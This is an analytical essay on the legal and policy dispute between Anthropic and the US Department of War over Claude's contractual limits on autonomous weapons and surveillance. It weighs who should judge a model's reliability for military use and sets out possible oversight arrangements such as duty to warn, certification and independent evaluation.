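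The majority described this as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use. But according to Michael's memorandum, the existing terms "clearly permitted" it, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object. If the department, the contract and Anthropic's chief executive all allowed the use, little was left to dispute by March. Since Anthropic could not stop a delivered model, the episode could at most support a worry about how the company might train the next version.

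### Two meanings of reliability

Anthropic feared that Claude would act when it should not, for example by attacking a civilian vehicle, while the government feared that it would fail to act when ordered. As Katsas put it at the May hearing, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, likewise argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter a technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

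Both kinds of failure make a system less reliable, and reducing one can increase the other. Suppose a developer offers two versions of an air defence model, and testers run both on the same 1,000 objects, some of them friendly aircraft and the rest enemy missiles.

| | Cautious version | Permissive version |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft it attacks | 1 | 6 |
| Enemy missiles it lets through | 4 | 1 |
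| Total errors | 5 | 7 |

The cautious version makes fewer errors, but it is not necessarily the better one to use. Let F be the harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft and M the harm from letting a missile through. The permissive version does less harm if

6F + M < F + 4M

which is true when M is more than about 1.7 times F. A commander defending a crowded base might well choose the permissive version, while a developer worried about killing a friendly crew might choose the other. They could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which model was reliable enough.

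Every copy of a model has the same trained restriction, so a whole force could lose the same function at once. But a commander can plan around a restriction the developer has announced, so the government's fear is more justified for hidden or vague restrictions than for the two that Anthropic had written down.

Both sides' arguments also relied on the unpredictability of language models. Amodei cited their "basic unpredictability" as a reason to keep them out of autonomous weapons. At the May hearing, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", and both suggested that this helped to justify treating Claude as a risk. If the department can't predict whether Claude will follow an order, it also has a reason not to let Claude fire weapons. The government conceded that other models are black boxes too, so the department won't necessarily get a more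 predictable model by switching to a supplier it trusts more.

### What neither court decided

Neither court decided whether Claude is fit to control autonomous weapons. Lin recorded Anthropic's belief that it was not, but did not test that belief. Her March order, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, describes the disagreement as part of "an important public debate". The majority in Washington did not need to settle the question, because the department could exclude Claude whether or not Anthropic was right about the model's weaknesses.

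The courts also left open who ought to judge a model's reliability. The D.C. Circuit held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility. That settles who has the legal power to decide what the department buys, but it does not mean that the secretary knows how often a model fails, or that a developer has to supply a model for every lawful use. Lin did not hold that a developer's opinion of its model binds the department.

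Under both rulings, Anthropic may decline to sell Claude for autonomous weapons, and the department may decline to buy Claude with that restriction. The courts disagree about what else the government may do to a company that refuses such sales. The answer affects how much a developer risks by voicing a real concern about its model.

### The appeals

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. The company argues that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the required notice by asserting urgency in a single sentence. It also says it received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. Its free speech argument relies on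 Hegseth's own statements and Lin's findings.

On 20 November, when the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse predicted that it probably would. Since 2018, the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. That is a reason to take the petition seriously, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. The exclusion under section 4713 stands unless the court changes the result.

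The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, on 2 April. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal her August ruling. An appeal of the August ruling would matter more, because a challenge to a temporary order usually loses its purpose once the judge has issued a final one.

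If Anthropic won every appeal, it would regain the right to compete for the department's work, but the department could still choose a supplier that accepted "any lawful use".

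## The arguments for developer and government authority

The judges in Anthropic's cases left open who should decide whether a model is reliable enough for war. Some of the amicus briefs, which non-parties submit to influence the court, addressed that question. Nearly all the briefs backed Anthropic, but most objected mainly to how the government had punished the company. The table draws largely on *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026).

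| Who filed | Side | Main argument | View of Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired officers and former service secretaries | Anthropic | Civilian leaders misused security powers as "retribution" | None reported |
| Employees of OpenAI and Google | Anthropic | The department could have cancelled the contract and found another supplier | Justified, because current models are not reliable enough |
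| Four technology trade associations | Anthropic | A dispute over contract terms is not a supply chain risk | Commercial terms like any others |
| Catholic theologians and ethicists | Anthropic | Boundaries on dangerous technology show "caution, not defiance" | Justified on moral grounds |
| Four human rights groups | Neither | The military's existing use of Claude is already illegal | Too narrow |
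| America First Policy Institute | Government | Officials who answer to the public must decide how the country fights | An unacceptable private veto |

The number of briefs on each side is therefore little evidence of who should decide. The retired officers and former secretaries, 22 of them according to Newsday, could believe without contradiction that Hegseth had abused his powers and that Anthropic should have dropped its limits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) accepts that Congress gave the department substantial power over supply chain risks, but still supports the company.

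### The developer knows the model best

At full strength, the argument from expertise goes like this:

1. The developer knows better than anyone else how its model fails.
2. Whoever knows best how a system fails should decide what people may use it for.
3. Therefore, the developer should decide what people may use its model for.

Amodei does not claim this much. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But he used Anthropic's knowledge of Claude to defend a limit that the department had rejected, and that defence depends on something like the second premise.

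The first premise is partly true. Developers know most about training data and internal workings, though outsiders have found several failure modes and only the military can see others. Engineers at competing companies share Anthropic's opinion. The OpenAI and Google employees wrote that the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among them. They had no obvious commercial reason to help a competitor, but Lima-Strong and Hendrix mention no error rates in their summary of the employees' brief.

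The second premise is the weak one. A surgeon knows better than the patient how often an operation goes wrong, but the patient decides whether the risk is worth taking. Similarly, Anthropic might know that Claude misidentifies 2% of vehicles, but that figure doesn't determine whether a commander should accept that risk to save a convoy under attack.

A defender of the developer could reply that some failure rates are too high for any reasonable person to accept. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, writes that generative AI is often only 50% accurate. If a model picked the wrong target half the time, using it would make sense only if a correct strike did more good than a wrong strike did harm. Hardly anyone would accept that error rate in a town, so the expert's measurement would in effect settle whether to use the model there. But Khlaaf's figure covers generative AI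 in general, and Anthropic has not published one for Claude. Without it, the department can't tell whether Claude is that unreliable or whether Anthropic is more cautious than a commander would be.

A developer's "no" also arguably deserves more weight than its "yes". If OpenAI announced that its model was fit to fire missiles alone, no sensible army would deploy it on the company's word, because OpenAI has an interest in promoting its own product. A developer that warns against a use is usually giving up money. A mistaken warning also tends to do less damage than a mistaken approval, because the military can go on using whatever it used before, though it can still lead to deaths if the existing defence is failing. These are good reasons to take a developer's warnings seriously and investigate them, but they don't make the warnings binding.

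### A maker should not supply a product it believes unsafe

Amodei's statement of 26 February also contains the argument that a company should not knowingly supply a product for a use in which it expects the product to kill people by mistake. On this argument, Anthropic should not supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons, because it expects Claude to make such mistakes in them. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* (2026) similarly interprets the limits as an attempt to keep such weapons within safe technical bounds, not as a rejection of the weapons themselves.

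If Anthropic sincerely believes the product is unsafe, it has a reason not to sell it, even if the department disagrees. This argument doesn't require Anthropic to know more than the government or to have any authority over it.

Every weapon puts soldiers and civilians at risk. Artillery shells sometimes land on the wrong house, and a manufacturer that refused to accept any risk could not sell them. Anthropic also accepted some risk when it supplied Claude for operational planning and intelligence analysis. Its principle must therefore be that a company should not supply a product whose risk is unreasonable, and expertise cannot determine which risks are unreasonable.

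According to Tech Justice Law's *TJL & Human Rights Organizations File Brief in Anthropic v. DOW* (2026), Anthropic's limit overlooks the danger that semi-autonomous AI poses to civilians. The human rights groups argued that the military's use of Claude left people too little time to judge whether each target was lawful. Khlaaf similarly thinks that the attention to companies' red lines distracts from how inaccurate models are at targeting in general.

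Anthropic could reply that a human reviewer catches some of the model's mistakes. That distinction is reasonable if reviewers have the time and information to catch them, but the strike on the school in Minab is a reason to doubt that they always do. If the principle is sound, Anthropic should probably have asked for evidence about human review before allowing Claude to be used in targeting.

American law gives suppliers of military equipment a reason to warn the government about dangers they know of. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter blamed the design of its escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor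 knew about.

Under this rule, the supplier must warn the government, which may then go ahead. That favours the department, but the rule is poorly suited to an "any lawful use" contract. The government approves precise specifications for a helicopter hatch, whereas such a contract doesn't list the tasks that Claude will do. A developer might therefore doubt that the rule would protect it. Even if the rule did protect it from a lawsuit, a developer that expected people to die would still think the sale was wrong.

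### A seller may choose what to sell

A simpler argument, from commercial freedom, is that a company may decline to sell a product, so it may also sell it for some uses and not for others. The department can take the offer or buy elsewhere.

Both sides accept that the department can choose its contractors and that a company can turn it down. Amodei wrote that choosing contractors is the department's "prerogative". According to KVIA, a group of former judges told the D.C. Circuit that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic". In a brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, former national security officials accepted that the department could prefer another product but not that it could punish Anthropic for its "conscientious beliefs". On the government's side, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute agrees that a company may "decline its business".

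Thayer objects to a supplier keeping control after the sale. He wrote that a company that gains from having its product built into the military's systems cannot also expect to keep "a private veto" over what the military lawfully does. The disagreement is therefore about whether restricting use is a way of declining to sell or a way of controlling the buyer. People use "veto" for several different things a supplier can do, and these affect a commander very differently.

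| What the supplier does | Example | What a commander faces during an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the work | Google did not renew its contract to analyse drone footage in 2018 | The product is not there, and the commander has planned without it |
| Sells with a written limit | Anthropic's two limits on Claude Gov | The product is there, but using it for a forbidden task breaks the contract |
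| Requires approval for particular uses | What Michael says Anthropic proposed, and Anthropic denies | The commander has to ask, and the supplier may refuse |
| Keeps the power to cut off service | SpaceX's refusal to extend Starlink to Crimea | The supplier can prevent the operation |

Only the last two let the supplier decide something during an operation. A written limit is closer to declining the work, because the supplier decides before delivery and both sides know what the limit is. But unlike declining the work, a written limit restricts what the military does with software it already has and may be able to use for the forbidden task.

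TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) treats such restrictions as normal. It says Congress has required agencies for over 30 years to buy commercially available technology where practicable. Buying on commercial terms saves the government from paying for its own research and lengthy testing. The associations warn that if a dispute over terms can lead to exclusion, companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk.

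The associations have a financial interest in that argument, and it has limits. A licence term that determines which weapons a country can build is much more consequential than a commercial term the military would not object to, such as a cap on the number of users. Still, the department knew the terms when it chose to buy a general commercial product instead of paying for one built to its own specifications.

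The government's best reply is that it can come to depend on a product. A buyer may freely accept a limit when it first tries a product, then find two years later that hundreds of systems rely on it. Leigh Ann O'Neill of the America First Policy Institute makes this argument in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O’Neill, 2026). She says that once a company is "materially intertwined" with national security, the government may treat conditions on its product as a serious concern. The department took about seven months to replace Claude, so the concern is real. But the department knew about Anthropic's two limits before it came to depend on Claude, and it could have reduced the danger by keeping a second supplier.

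Free speech groups argued for a stronger version of Anthropic's right to refuse. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute said that Claude's answers express Anthropic's choices, so forcing the company to change them would be compelled speech. That may be persuasive when Claude writes an essay, but it is harder to accept when Claude sends coordinates to a missile launcher, since nobody would take the coordinates as Anthropic's opinion. If the argument succeeded, it would protect a developer's limit whether or not the model was reliable.

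### Limits are needed while law and testing lag

Employees of OpenAI and Google defended developers' limits as a stopgap. They wrote that, in the absence of public law, such limits are "a vital safeguard" against the models' "catastrophic misuse", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They reason that the models are already here without rules to govern them, so only developers can act in the meantime. Amodei similarly argues that autonomous weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today".

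There is some evidence for the gap. Michael said in March 2026 that the military was still developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that Hegseth's January memorandum had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The requirement was still in Directive 3000.09, so Human Rights Watch may have overstated the change. But the department can rewrite its own directive without a vote in Congress.

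Small Wars Journal criticises "regulation by contract", in which procurement officers and companies negotiate rules that should come from legislation or international agreement. It argues that this lets one company's board, or its founder acting on conscience, set the rule for a whole technology. Congress has had years to ban autonomous weapons and has not done so. That may be a deliberate choice, which a company could be overriding if it bans them by contract.

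That criticism applies to the department as well. "Any lawful use" is also a contract term, and one official imposed it on every supplier by memorandum. Removing Anthropic's limits therefore left the decision to the department's own policies, rather than to a democratic rule, wherever Congress had not legislated.

The stopgap argument is weaker on how long a developer's limits should last. A temporary limit needs a condition for ending it, such as a statute or a test result, and Anthropic did not name one in its public statements. It also needs other developers to keep to the same limit. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University said in a report carried by PBS that Anthropic's bargaining power was limited because its peers had accepted the department's terms.

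The law professor Michael Dorf thinks both forbidden uses may already be illegal, mass surveillance under the Fourth Amendment and autonomous weapons under customary international law. According to Verdict, he still believes Anthropic had sound reasons to want explicit terms. If a contract permits every lawful use, the supplier has to rely on the government's reading of the law, and a court may never review that reading if the use is secret.

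The department's refusal is not enough evidence for Dorf's further inference that the department intends to do both things. Michael's stated reason was that he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years, which would explain the refusal even if the department had no such plan.

A group of former officials and technology leaders wrote in an open letter, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, that the question deserved "a proper democratic debate". Both sides could accept that in principle, but they disagree about which rule should apply until the debate is over. The side whose rule applies in the meantime has less reason to finish the debate quickly.

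### Elected officials answer for the use of force

The government's main argument concerns who has the right to decide, whatever they know. It can be set out as follows:

1. Decisions about the use of force should belong to people whom the public can hold to account.
2. The president and the officials under him are accountable in this way, and a company's executives are not.
3. Therefore, the government should decide what the military uses a model for.

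When Hegseth announced the designation, he wrote that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the armed forces' destiny. *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reproduces his post. Thayer wants "those most accountable to the American people" to set the terms of war.

The first premise is hard to reject. If a developer's limit causes a military defeat, voters cannot remove the developer's chief executive. Even a developer that made better decisions than the government would be a poor choice to set the limits, because the public could not correct its bad decisions.

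The second premise is true in form but weaker in practice, because the public can only hold officials to account for decisions it knows about. The department has not published its review of the Minab strike and won't say which autonomous weapons have passed senior review, and the government has redacted the oversight terms of OpenAI's contract. "Elected authority" also includes Congress, which has the constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces and whose members disagree with one another. On 27 February, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Hegseth that decisions to use deadly force "must remain in human hands" (Senator Markey's office, 2026). His letter shows that the secretary was not speaking for every elected official, though it is not law.

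Poor accountability, though, is a reason to improve oversight, not to give the decision to people who are even less accountable. The argument therefore still applies to who should have the final say, but it doesn't show that the decision will be a good one. The political scientist Peter Feaver, who studies relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, argues that elected civilians have a right to be wrong. A general who thinks a war is a mistake can advise against it, but has to carry it out or leave.

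Like the general, a developer can give advice that the government is free to ignore. But a company is outside the chain of command. It has taken no oath to obey, and declining to take part is closer to a citizen's refusal to enlist than to a soldier's disobedience. The government's right to be wrong about Claude doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to help.

Amodei's worry about armies of drones also counts against the government's argument. In remarks quoted by Salon (2026), he said that constitutional protections depend on there being "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". Taking people out of the chain of command would therefore weaken one of the checks that make civilian authority acceptable.

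Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) agrees that keeping a human involved in the decisions that lead to a strike partly addresses this worry. The remaining problem is that nobody appointed Anthropic to guard the Constitution. If the check matters this much, it should rest on more than one company's terms of service, which the company can change.

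### A commander cannot depend on a supplier's permission

O'Neill writes that operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure", and Michael said he needed a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle". The argument is that commanders shouldn't need a supplier's permission, because operations move faster than negotiations and the supplier may be slow, unreachable or unwilling.

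This is a convincing objection to requiring the supplier's permission during an operation. A military facing an incoming missile should not have to wait for a supplier's lawyer to approve its response. An enemy could also exploit the requirement by attacking in a way the supplier had not yet considered.

This argument is less convincing against a limit the supplier sets in advance. MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit it could not control how the military used Claude after deployment. A commander who knows about the limit can plan to use something else beyond it, as with the range of a missile.

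The comparison with a missile is incomplete, because a missile can't fly beyond its range, whereas Claude might well be able to do a forbidden task. A commander whose soldiers were dying would have to choose between breaking the contract and leaving a working tool unused. A limit that the commander would break gives little protection, but obeying it could lead to the deaths of people the tool might have saved. Anthropic has to accept that risk if it wants the limit to have any effect, and can defend doing so only by showing that the tool would probably cause more deaths than it prevented.

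Vague terms also make a developer's limits hard to apply. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that weapons lie on a spectrum from full human control to none, with no agreed definition of "autonomous". An officer might not know whether a particular use crosses Anthropic's line until lawyers have argued about it. "Any lawful use" is also vague in places, since deciding what counts as a proportionate attack under the law requires judgement. But the officer can ask a military lawyer about the law, and would be unwise to rely on that lawyer's reading of a supplier's contract.

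Hegseth's demand went further than this argument supports. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), he told Amodei that no company could dictate the terms of operational decisions "or object to individual use cases". A supplier's objection doesn't stop anything if the department overrules it, and a department that won't hear objections will miss the ones that turn out to be right.

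### The military knows the mission

According to Semafor, the military sees Claude as no different from any other technology or weapon it buys, and thinks it should decide how Claude is used. Commanders know what an attack would achieve, what else they could use, and what would happen if they did nothing. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on all of these, so commanders should make that judgement. An analyst quoted by Klepper and Ott (2026) said that military users know the risks of battlefield AI and have been thinking for almost a decade about how to reduce them.

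This is the argument from expertise again, with the military as the expert, and it has the same gap. A commander can know the mission without knowing how often the model will mistake a decoy for a launcher. An army usually learns this about a new weapon by writing a specification and testing the weapon against it for years. The department received Claude as a finished, general-purpose product that someone else had trained, so comparing it with other weapons assumes knowledge the department may not have.

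The department could try to acquire the ability to investigate failures and retrain the model itself, which would give it a much better claim to judge the model alone. Trope (2026) explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the department needs intellectual property rights that let it modify military AI systems "with or without" the contractor. It would also need engineers to do the work, and a licence doesn't provide them. An "any lawful use" term doesn't even give the department the right to modify the model.

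The term can also lead people to assume that a model is fit for a use because the use is lawful. The law rules out extreme unreliability by forbidding weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, but it sets no maximum failure rate. A model that identified the right vehicle 90% of the time might be lawful to use in some attacks and still be a terrible choice for them.

A government may also have reasons to ignore bad news. Defense One (2026) reported that Hegseth's January strategy lists "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" to eliminate. In a speech that month, Hegseth dismissed models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to the Daily Herald. A tester who finds that a popular model fails too often has to report the problem to people who have publicly committed to using the model quickly. The Army's failure to act on Patriot's known weaknesses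 before 2003 suggests that a government can ignore bad news even without such pressure from its leaders.

The military's knowledge is still necessary. A developer that has never seen a base under attack may greatly underestimate the harm from doing nothing. The department's claim to authority is strongest when it has tested the model and can show that it took the results into account.

### Companies have interests of their own

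The last argument for the government is that companies' limits may serve their own interests and not the public's, because companies answer to their owners and compete for staff and customers. Hegseth accused Anthropic of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives", and Thayer objects to "profit-seeking corporations" setting the terms of war.

Employees influence these decisions, so an executive who refuses a military contract may be trying to keep engineers from leaving. In 2018, staff objections contributed to Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, the drone footage contract. Nolan reports that in 2026 nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its deal and said the lines "deserved more deliberation than they got".

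Sam Altman, whose competing company had similar red lines, was still uneasy about a company resisting the government. He called it "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Altman had interests of his own, since he was in a public argument with Amodei at the time and had just won the contract. It is also not obvious that a company abandons democratic norms by turning down a sale and then going to court.

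Bad motives don't make a claim false. If Claude misreads infrared images, Anthropic's warning about it is true even if the company gave it to impress recruits. But motives matter more when nobody can check the claim, so Anthropic could have answered much of the suspicion by publishing a measured failure rate.

Any test for conflicts of interest should apply to officials as well as developers. Hegseth and Michael had staked their reputations on rapid adoption, so a supplier's warning was inconvenient for them. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave nobody in the dispute to make the decision.

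### A drone swarm too fast for human approval

A ban on fully autonomous weapons is hardest to defend in Michael's example of a laser protecting a sleeping base from drones. There, a delay could kill people, just as a mistake could. A hypothetical calculation can show what each side of the debate would need to know.

Suppose 20 armed drones are 60 seconds from the base, and each one that gets through kills two soldiers. An officer needs six seconds to check each target, so the laser can shoot down only 10 drones, and the other 10 kill 20 soldiers. Without human approval, the laser needs two seconds per drone and can fire at all 20. If the model misses 5% of them, an average of one drone gets through and kills two soldiers. In this example, removing the officer's approval would save 18 lives per attack on average.

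The danger is that the model will also fire at friendly aircraft. Suppose that each wrong shot brings down a helicopter with a crew of four, and that an officer would never have approved it. Let r be the chance that the model fires at a friendly helicopter flying past, and N the number of such flights, for every real attack, that pass while the laser is in automatic mode. Automatic mode saves lives overall if

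4 × N × r < 18

Everything now depends on when the laser is in automatic mode.

| When the laser fires without approval | Friendly flights per attack (N) | Highest acceptable r |
|---|---|---|
| Only after an officer confirms that a swarm is coming | 4 | No limit: even shooting down all four would kill 16 people, fewer than the 18 saved |
| All day, every day | 10,000 | 0.045%, or about 1 in 2,200 |

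The same model, doing the same lawful task, could be clearly acceptable in one case and dangerous in the other. In the first case, the model could be very unreliable and still worth using, and a commander could reduce the danger further by telling the helicopters to land. In the second, by the rule of three, testers would need to see about 6,700 friendly flights without a wrong shot before they could be 95% confident that the model was good enough.

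In the government's view, the example shows why a blanket ban is a mistake. A developer that insisted on approval for each shot would be responsible for 18 avoidable deaths per attack and could not justify them to the soldiers' families. The department also knows N and, unlike any supplier, can change it.

But "any lawful use" doesn't help the commander choose a setting. Shooting at attacking drones is lawful in both cases, and someone still has to estimate r. The developer can help by explaining what the model tends to misidentify, such as a helicopter seen from the front at night, and the military can test for those errors on a range. If neither does so, a commander who leaves the laser on all day is risking the lives of helicopter crews without knowing how great the risk is.

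The example is less damaging to Anthropic than Michael suggests. Michael himself says the company offered an exception for the drone swarm, so the two sides wanted the same outcome on this task. A laser also doesn't necessarily need a large language model. The Patriot system has been able to fire automatically for decades with purpose-built software. Anthropic's refusal would lead to more deaths only if Claude did the job better than whatever the base would otherwise use.

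The two views lead to different conclusions when the commander wants to use the model for a slightly different task. Suppose the drones arrive in waves from trucks parked near a village, and the commander wants the same model to find the trucks and attack them. An exception for shooting down drones wouldn't cover this. Michael would say that a commander under attack should not have to negotiate a new exception. Anthropic could answer that the model's record against drones in an empty sky is almost no evidence of whether it can tell a launch truck from a farmer's truck.

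If the waves are ten minutes apart, an officer has time to look at each truck, and a rule requiring human approval does little harm. If the trucks fire and drive off within 30 seconds, approval may come too late, and the next wave will kill more soldiers. The government should decide how many villagers the commander may put at risk to prevent that, but it can't decide sensibly until someone has tested the model on trucks.

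## Ways to divide the decision

The developer has part of the evidence about a model's reliability, the military has another part, and officials have the authority to act on it. The department could use contracts or its own policy to bring the evidence and authority together in four ways: a duty to warn, certification, independent evaluation and joint testing. Congress could also set rules by statute, and governments could agree on some international rules.

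An invented example shows how the first four ways would differ. A developer finds that its model misidentifies vehicles in drone footage when jamming degrades the picture. On public images with simulated jamming, it gets 12 of 150 wrong, or 8%, compared with 1% on clear images. With so few images, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. A military command already uses the model to propose targets to officers, and the model examines about 50 vehicles a day in jammed footage.

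### A duty to warn

In the simplest arrangement, the developer must tell the department about any danger it knows of, and the department decides what to do. American law already encourages this. *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) protects a contractor that built to the government's precise specifications from liability for design defects, but only if it warned of the dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

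The Supreme Court decided the case five to four. It reasoned that companies would refuse the work or charge more for it if they could be sued for following a design the government had chosen. Under the duty to warn, a company that hides a danger to keep its contract can still be held liable.

In the jamming example, the developer could send a classified notice within a day. An official would then decide whether the command should keep using the model. If the developer disagreed with the decision, it could object again but could not stop the use. This should suit the department, because it would get the developer's knowledge without giving the developer a veto.

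Two of the U.S. Supreme Court's examples suggest why this protection fits a general-purpose model badly. In one, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies how much cooling it needs, but not how to build it. A state could still require the manufacturer to add a safety feature, because that would not conflict with the contract. In the other, an official orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outward, as the hatch in the Boyle case did. The Court thought the government would have no significant interest in that feature, so the manufacturer could not use the order as a defence.

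Buying a commercial language model is much like ordering a helicopter by model number, so even a good warning about jamming might not protect the developer. The department could reduce this risk by recording a decision for each use. For example, it could record that it knows about the 8% error rate and accepts it as long as an officer checks every target against a second source. That record would look more like an approved specification, though a court might not accept it as one.

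*Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) reports that critics have also long objected to the protection because it comes from judges rather than a statute. Lawyers were still arguing about its reach in 2025, when the consumer group Public Citizen (2025) filed a Supreme Court brief on whether the reasoning behind the protection shields contractors whose actions injure soldiers. Congress could settle the matter for AI by passing a law that protects developers who warn.

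If warning brings legal protection, a duty to warn gives a developer a reason to warn about everything, and an officer will not find the sentence about jamming in a list of 400 possible problems. A useful warning needs to state the conditions it applies to, the measured error rate and the number of tests behind it. It also needs to reach the people using the model, unlike the analyst's note about Minab.

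The developer also can't warn about failures it never sees. On a system like Claude Gov, the department would notice most failures first, so it must have a duty to report them to the developer. A supplier must also be able to give warnings without being penalised for them. If a warning might lead to a supply chain risk designation, the supplier's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible.

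### Certification inside government

When armed forces decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly, they already separate those who supply the evidence from those who make the decision. The manufacturer supplies drawings, calculations and test results. Engineers who neither run the aircraft programme nor command the squadron compare these with agreed criteria, and a technical authority signs the clearance. The clearance can include limits on speed, weight or weather. The government sets these limits on use, based largely on the manufacturer's evidence.

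An authority of this kind could respond to the jamming report by barring the command from using the model's proposals when the video signal falls below a certain quality. It would then ask for more tests, including some on the department's own footage. A commander who needed to exceed the limit could ask a senior official for a waiver, and there would be a record of who had accepted the risk.

The temporary restriction matters because certification is slow. Suppose the review takes 60 days. If the command keeps using the model during the review, the model will examine about 3,000 vehicles in jammed footage and misidentify about 240. Officers who catch 90% of the mistakes will still miss 24. With the restriction, officers have to examine the jammed footage themselves, which takes longer, and they will make mistakes too. The authority therefore has to make a rough decision about the risk on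 the first day, before it has good evidence.

Certification also depends on engineers who can check what the manufacturer gives them. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had prepared a safety case that was full of errors and missed the danger. Neither the Ministry of Defence's project team nor the independent adviser had examined the safety case properly. Britain then created a separate Military Aviation Authority.

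The same could happen with a language model. If the authority can't inspect the training data or run its own tests, it will mostly be giving official approval to the developer's opinion. The authority would also need protection from officials who want the model in service quickly.

Another difficulty is that developers release new models frequently, whereas an aircraft design may stay in service for decades. A static model such as Claude Gov is easier to certify than a hosted service, because engineers test the same model that officers will use. The developer of a hosted service might change a filter the day after the tests. The president's June memorandum partly addresses this by directing agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, according to Just Security. Under that rule, an authority could keep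 the old version in service until the new one had passed.

Congress has ordered something close to certification, but on a slow timetable. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires a team of officials to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027, and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the act sets no performance thresholds, and that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year. A system used only by a targeting cell of 60 officers would fall below that number, although its mistakes could kill people. The chief digital and AI officer, who leads the team, is also responsible for getting the department to adopt AI, so the team is less independent than an airworthiness authority.

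### Independent evaluators

An independent evaluator would have access to both the model and the military's data, and could therefore measure what neither side can measure alone. In the example, the evaluator runs the model on the command's recordings of two enemy jammers. It makes mistakes on 3% of vehicles with the common jammer and 25% with a rarer one, which accounts for a tenth of the jammed footage. The overall error rate is

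0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 25% = 5.2%

The developer's estimate of 8% was therefore too high on average but far too low for the rarer jammer. A commander needs both figures, because the enemy might start using the rarer jammer everywhere. The developer could not have learned this from public images, and the command might never have separated the two jammers.

The evaluator would report its findings to the developer and the department but would not decide how to use the model. If the department rejected the findings, it could be required to explain why in writing to the evaluator and the congressional defence committees. This would make a bad decision harder to hide, though a determined secretary could still go ahead with it.

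Several organisations could do part of this work now:

| Organisation | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing-oversight office | Access to weapons tests and a duty in law to report on them | Staff, and independence from the secretary |
| Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Cleared engineers, and rules against competing with companies | Income that does not depend on the department |
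| The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Experience of testing frontier models | A regular role in military targeting |
| The UK AI Security Institute | Experience of testing frontier models, including Mythos 5 | A claim to see American targeting data |
| Universities and non-profit evaluators | Independence from both sides | Clearances for most staff, and mission data |

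None of them appears to have the developer's full cooperation, the military's footage and a secure budget all at once. The closest precedent is in nuclear security. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, has tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge and helped Anthropic develop a classifier that detects it. The work combined the agency's knowledge of which information was dangerous with Anthropic's knowledge of the model. A similar arrangement for testing vehicle identification would be harder, since the evaluators would need current footage of real operations.

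Lack of money may be the most immediate obstacle. The department's latest budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee has proposed regional test hubs and a national repository of test facilities, including academic and non-profit ones. These could help evaluators find a range with a jammer, but they would still need permission to test the model and report what they found.

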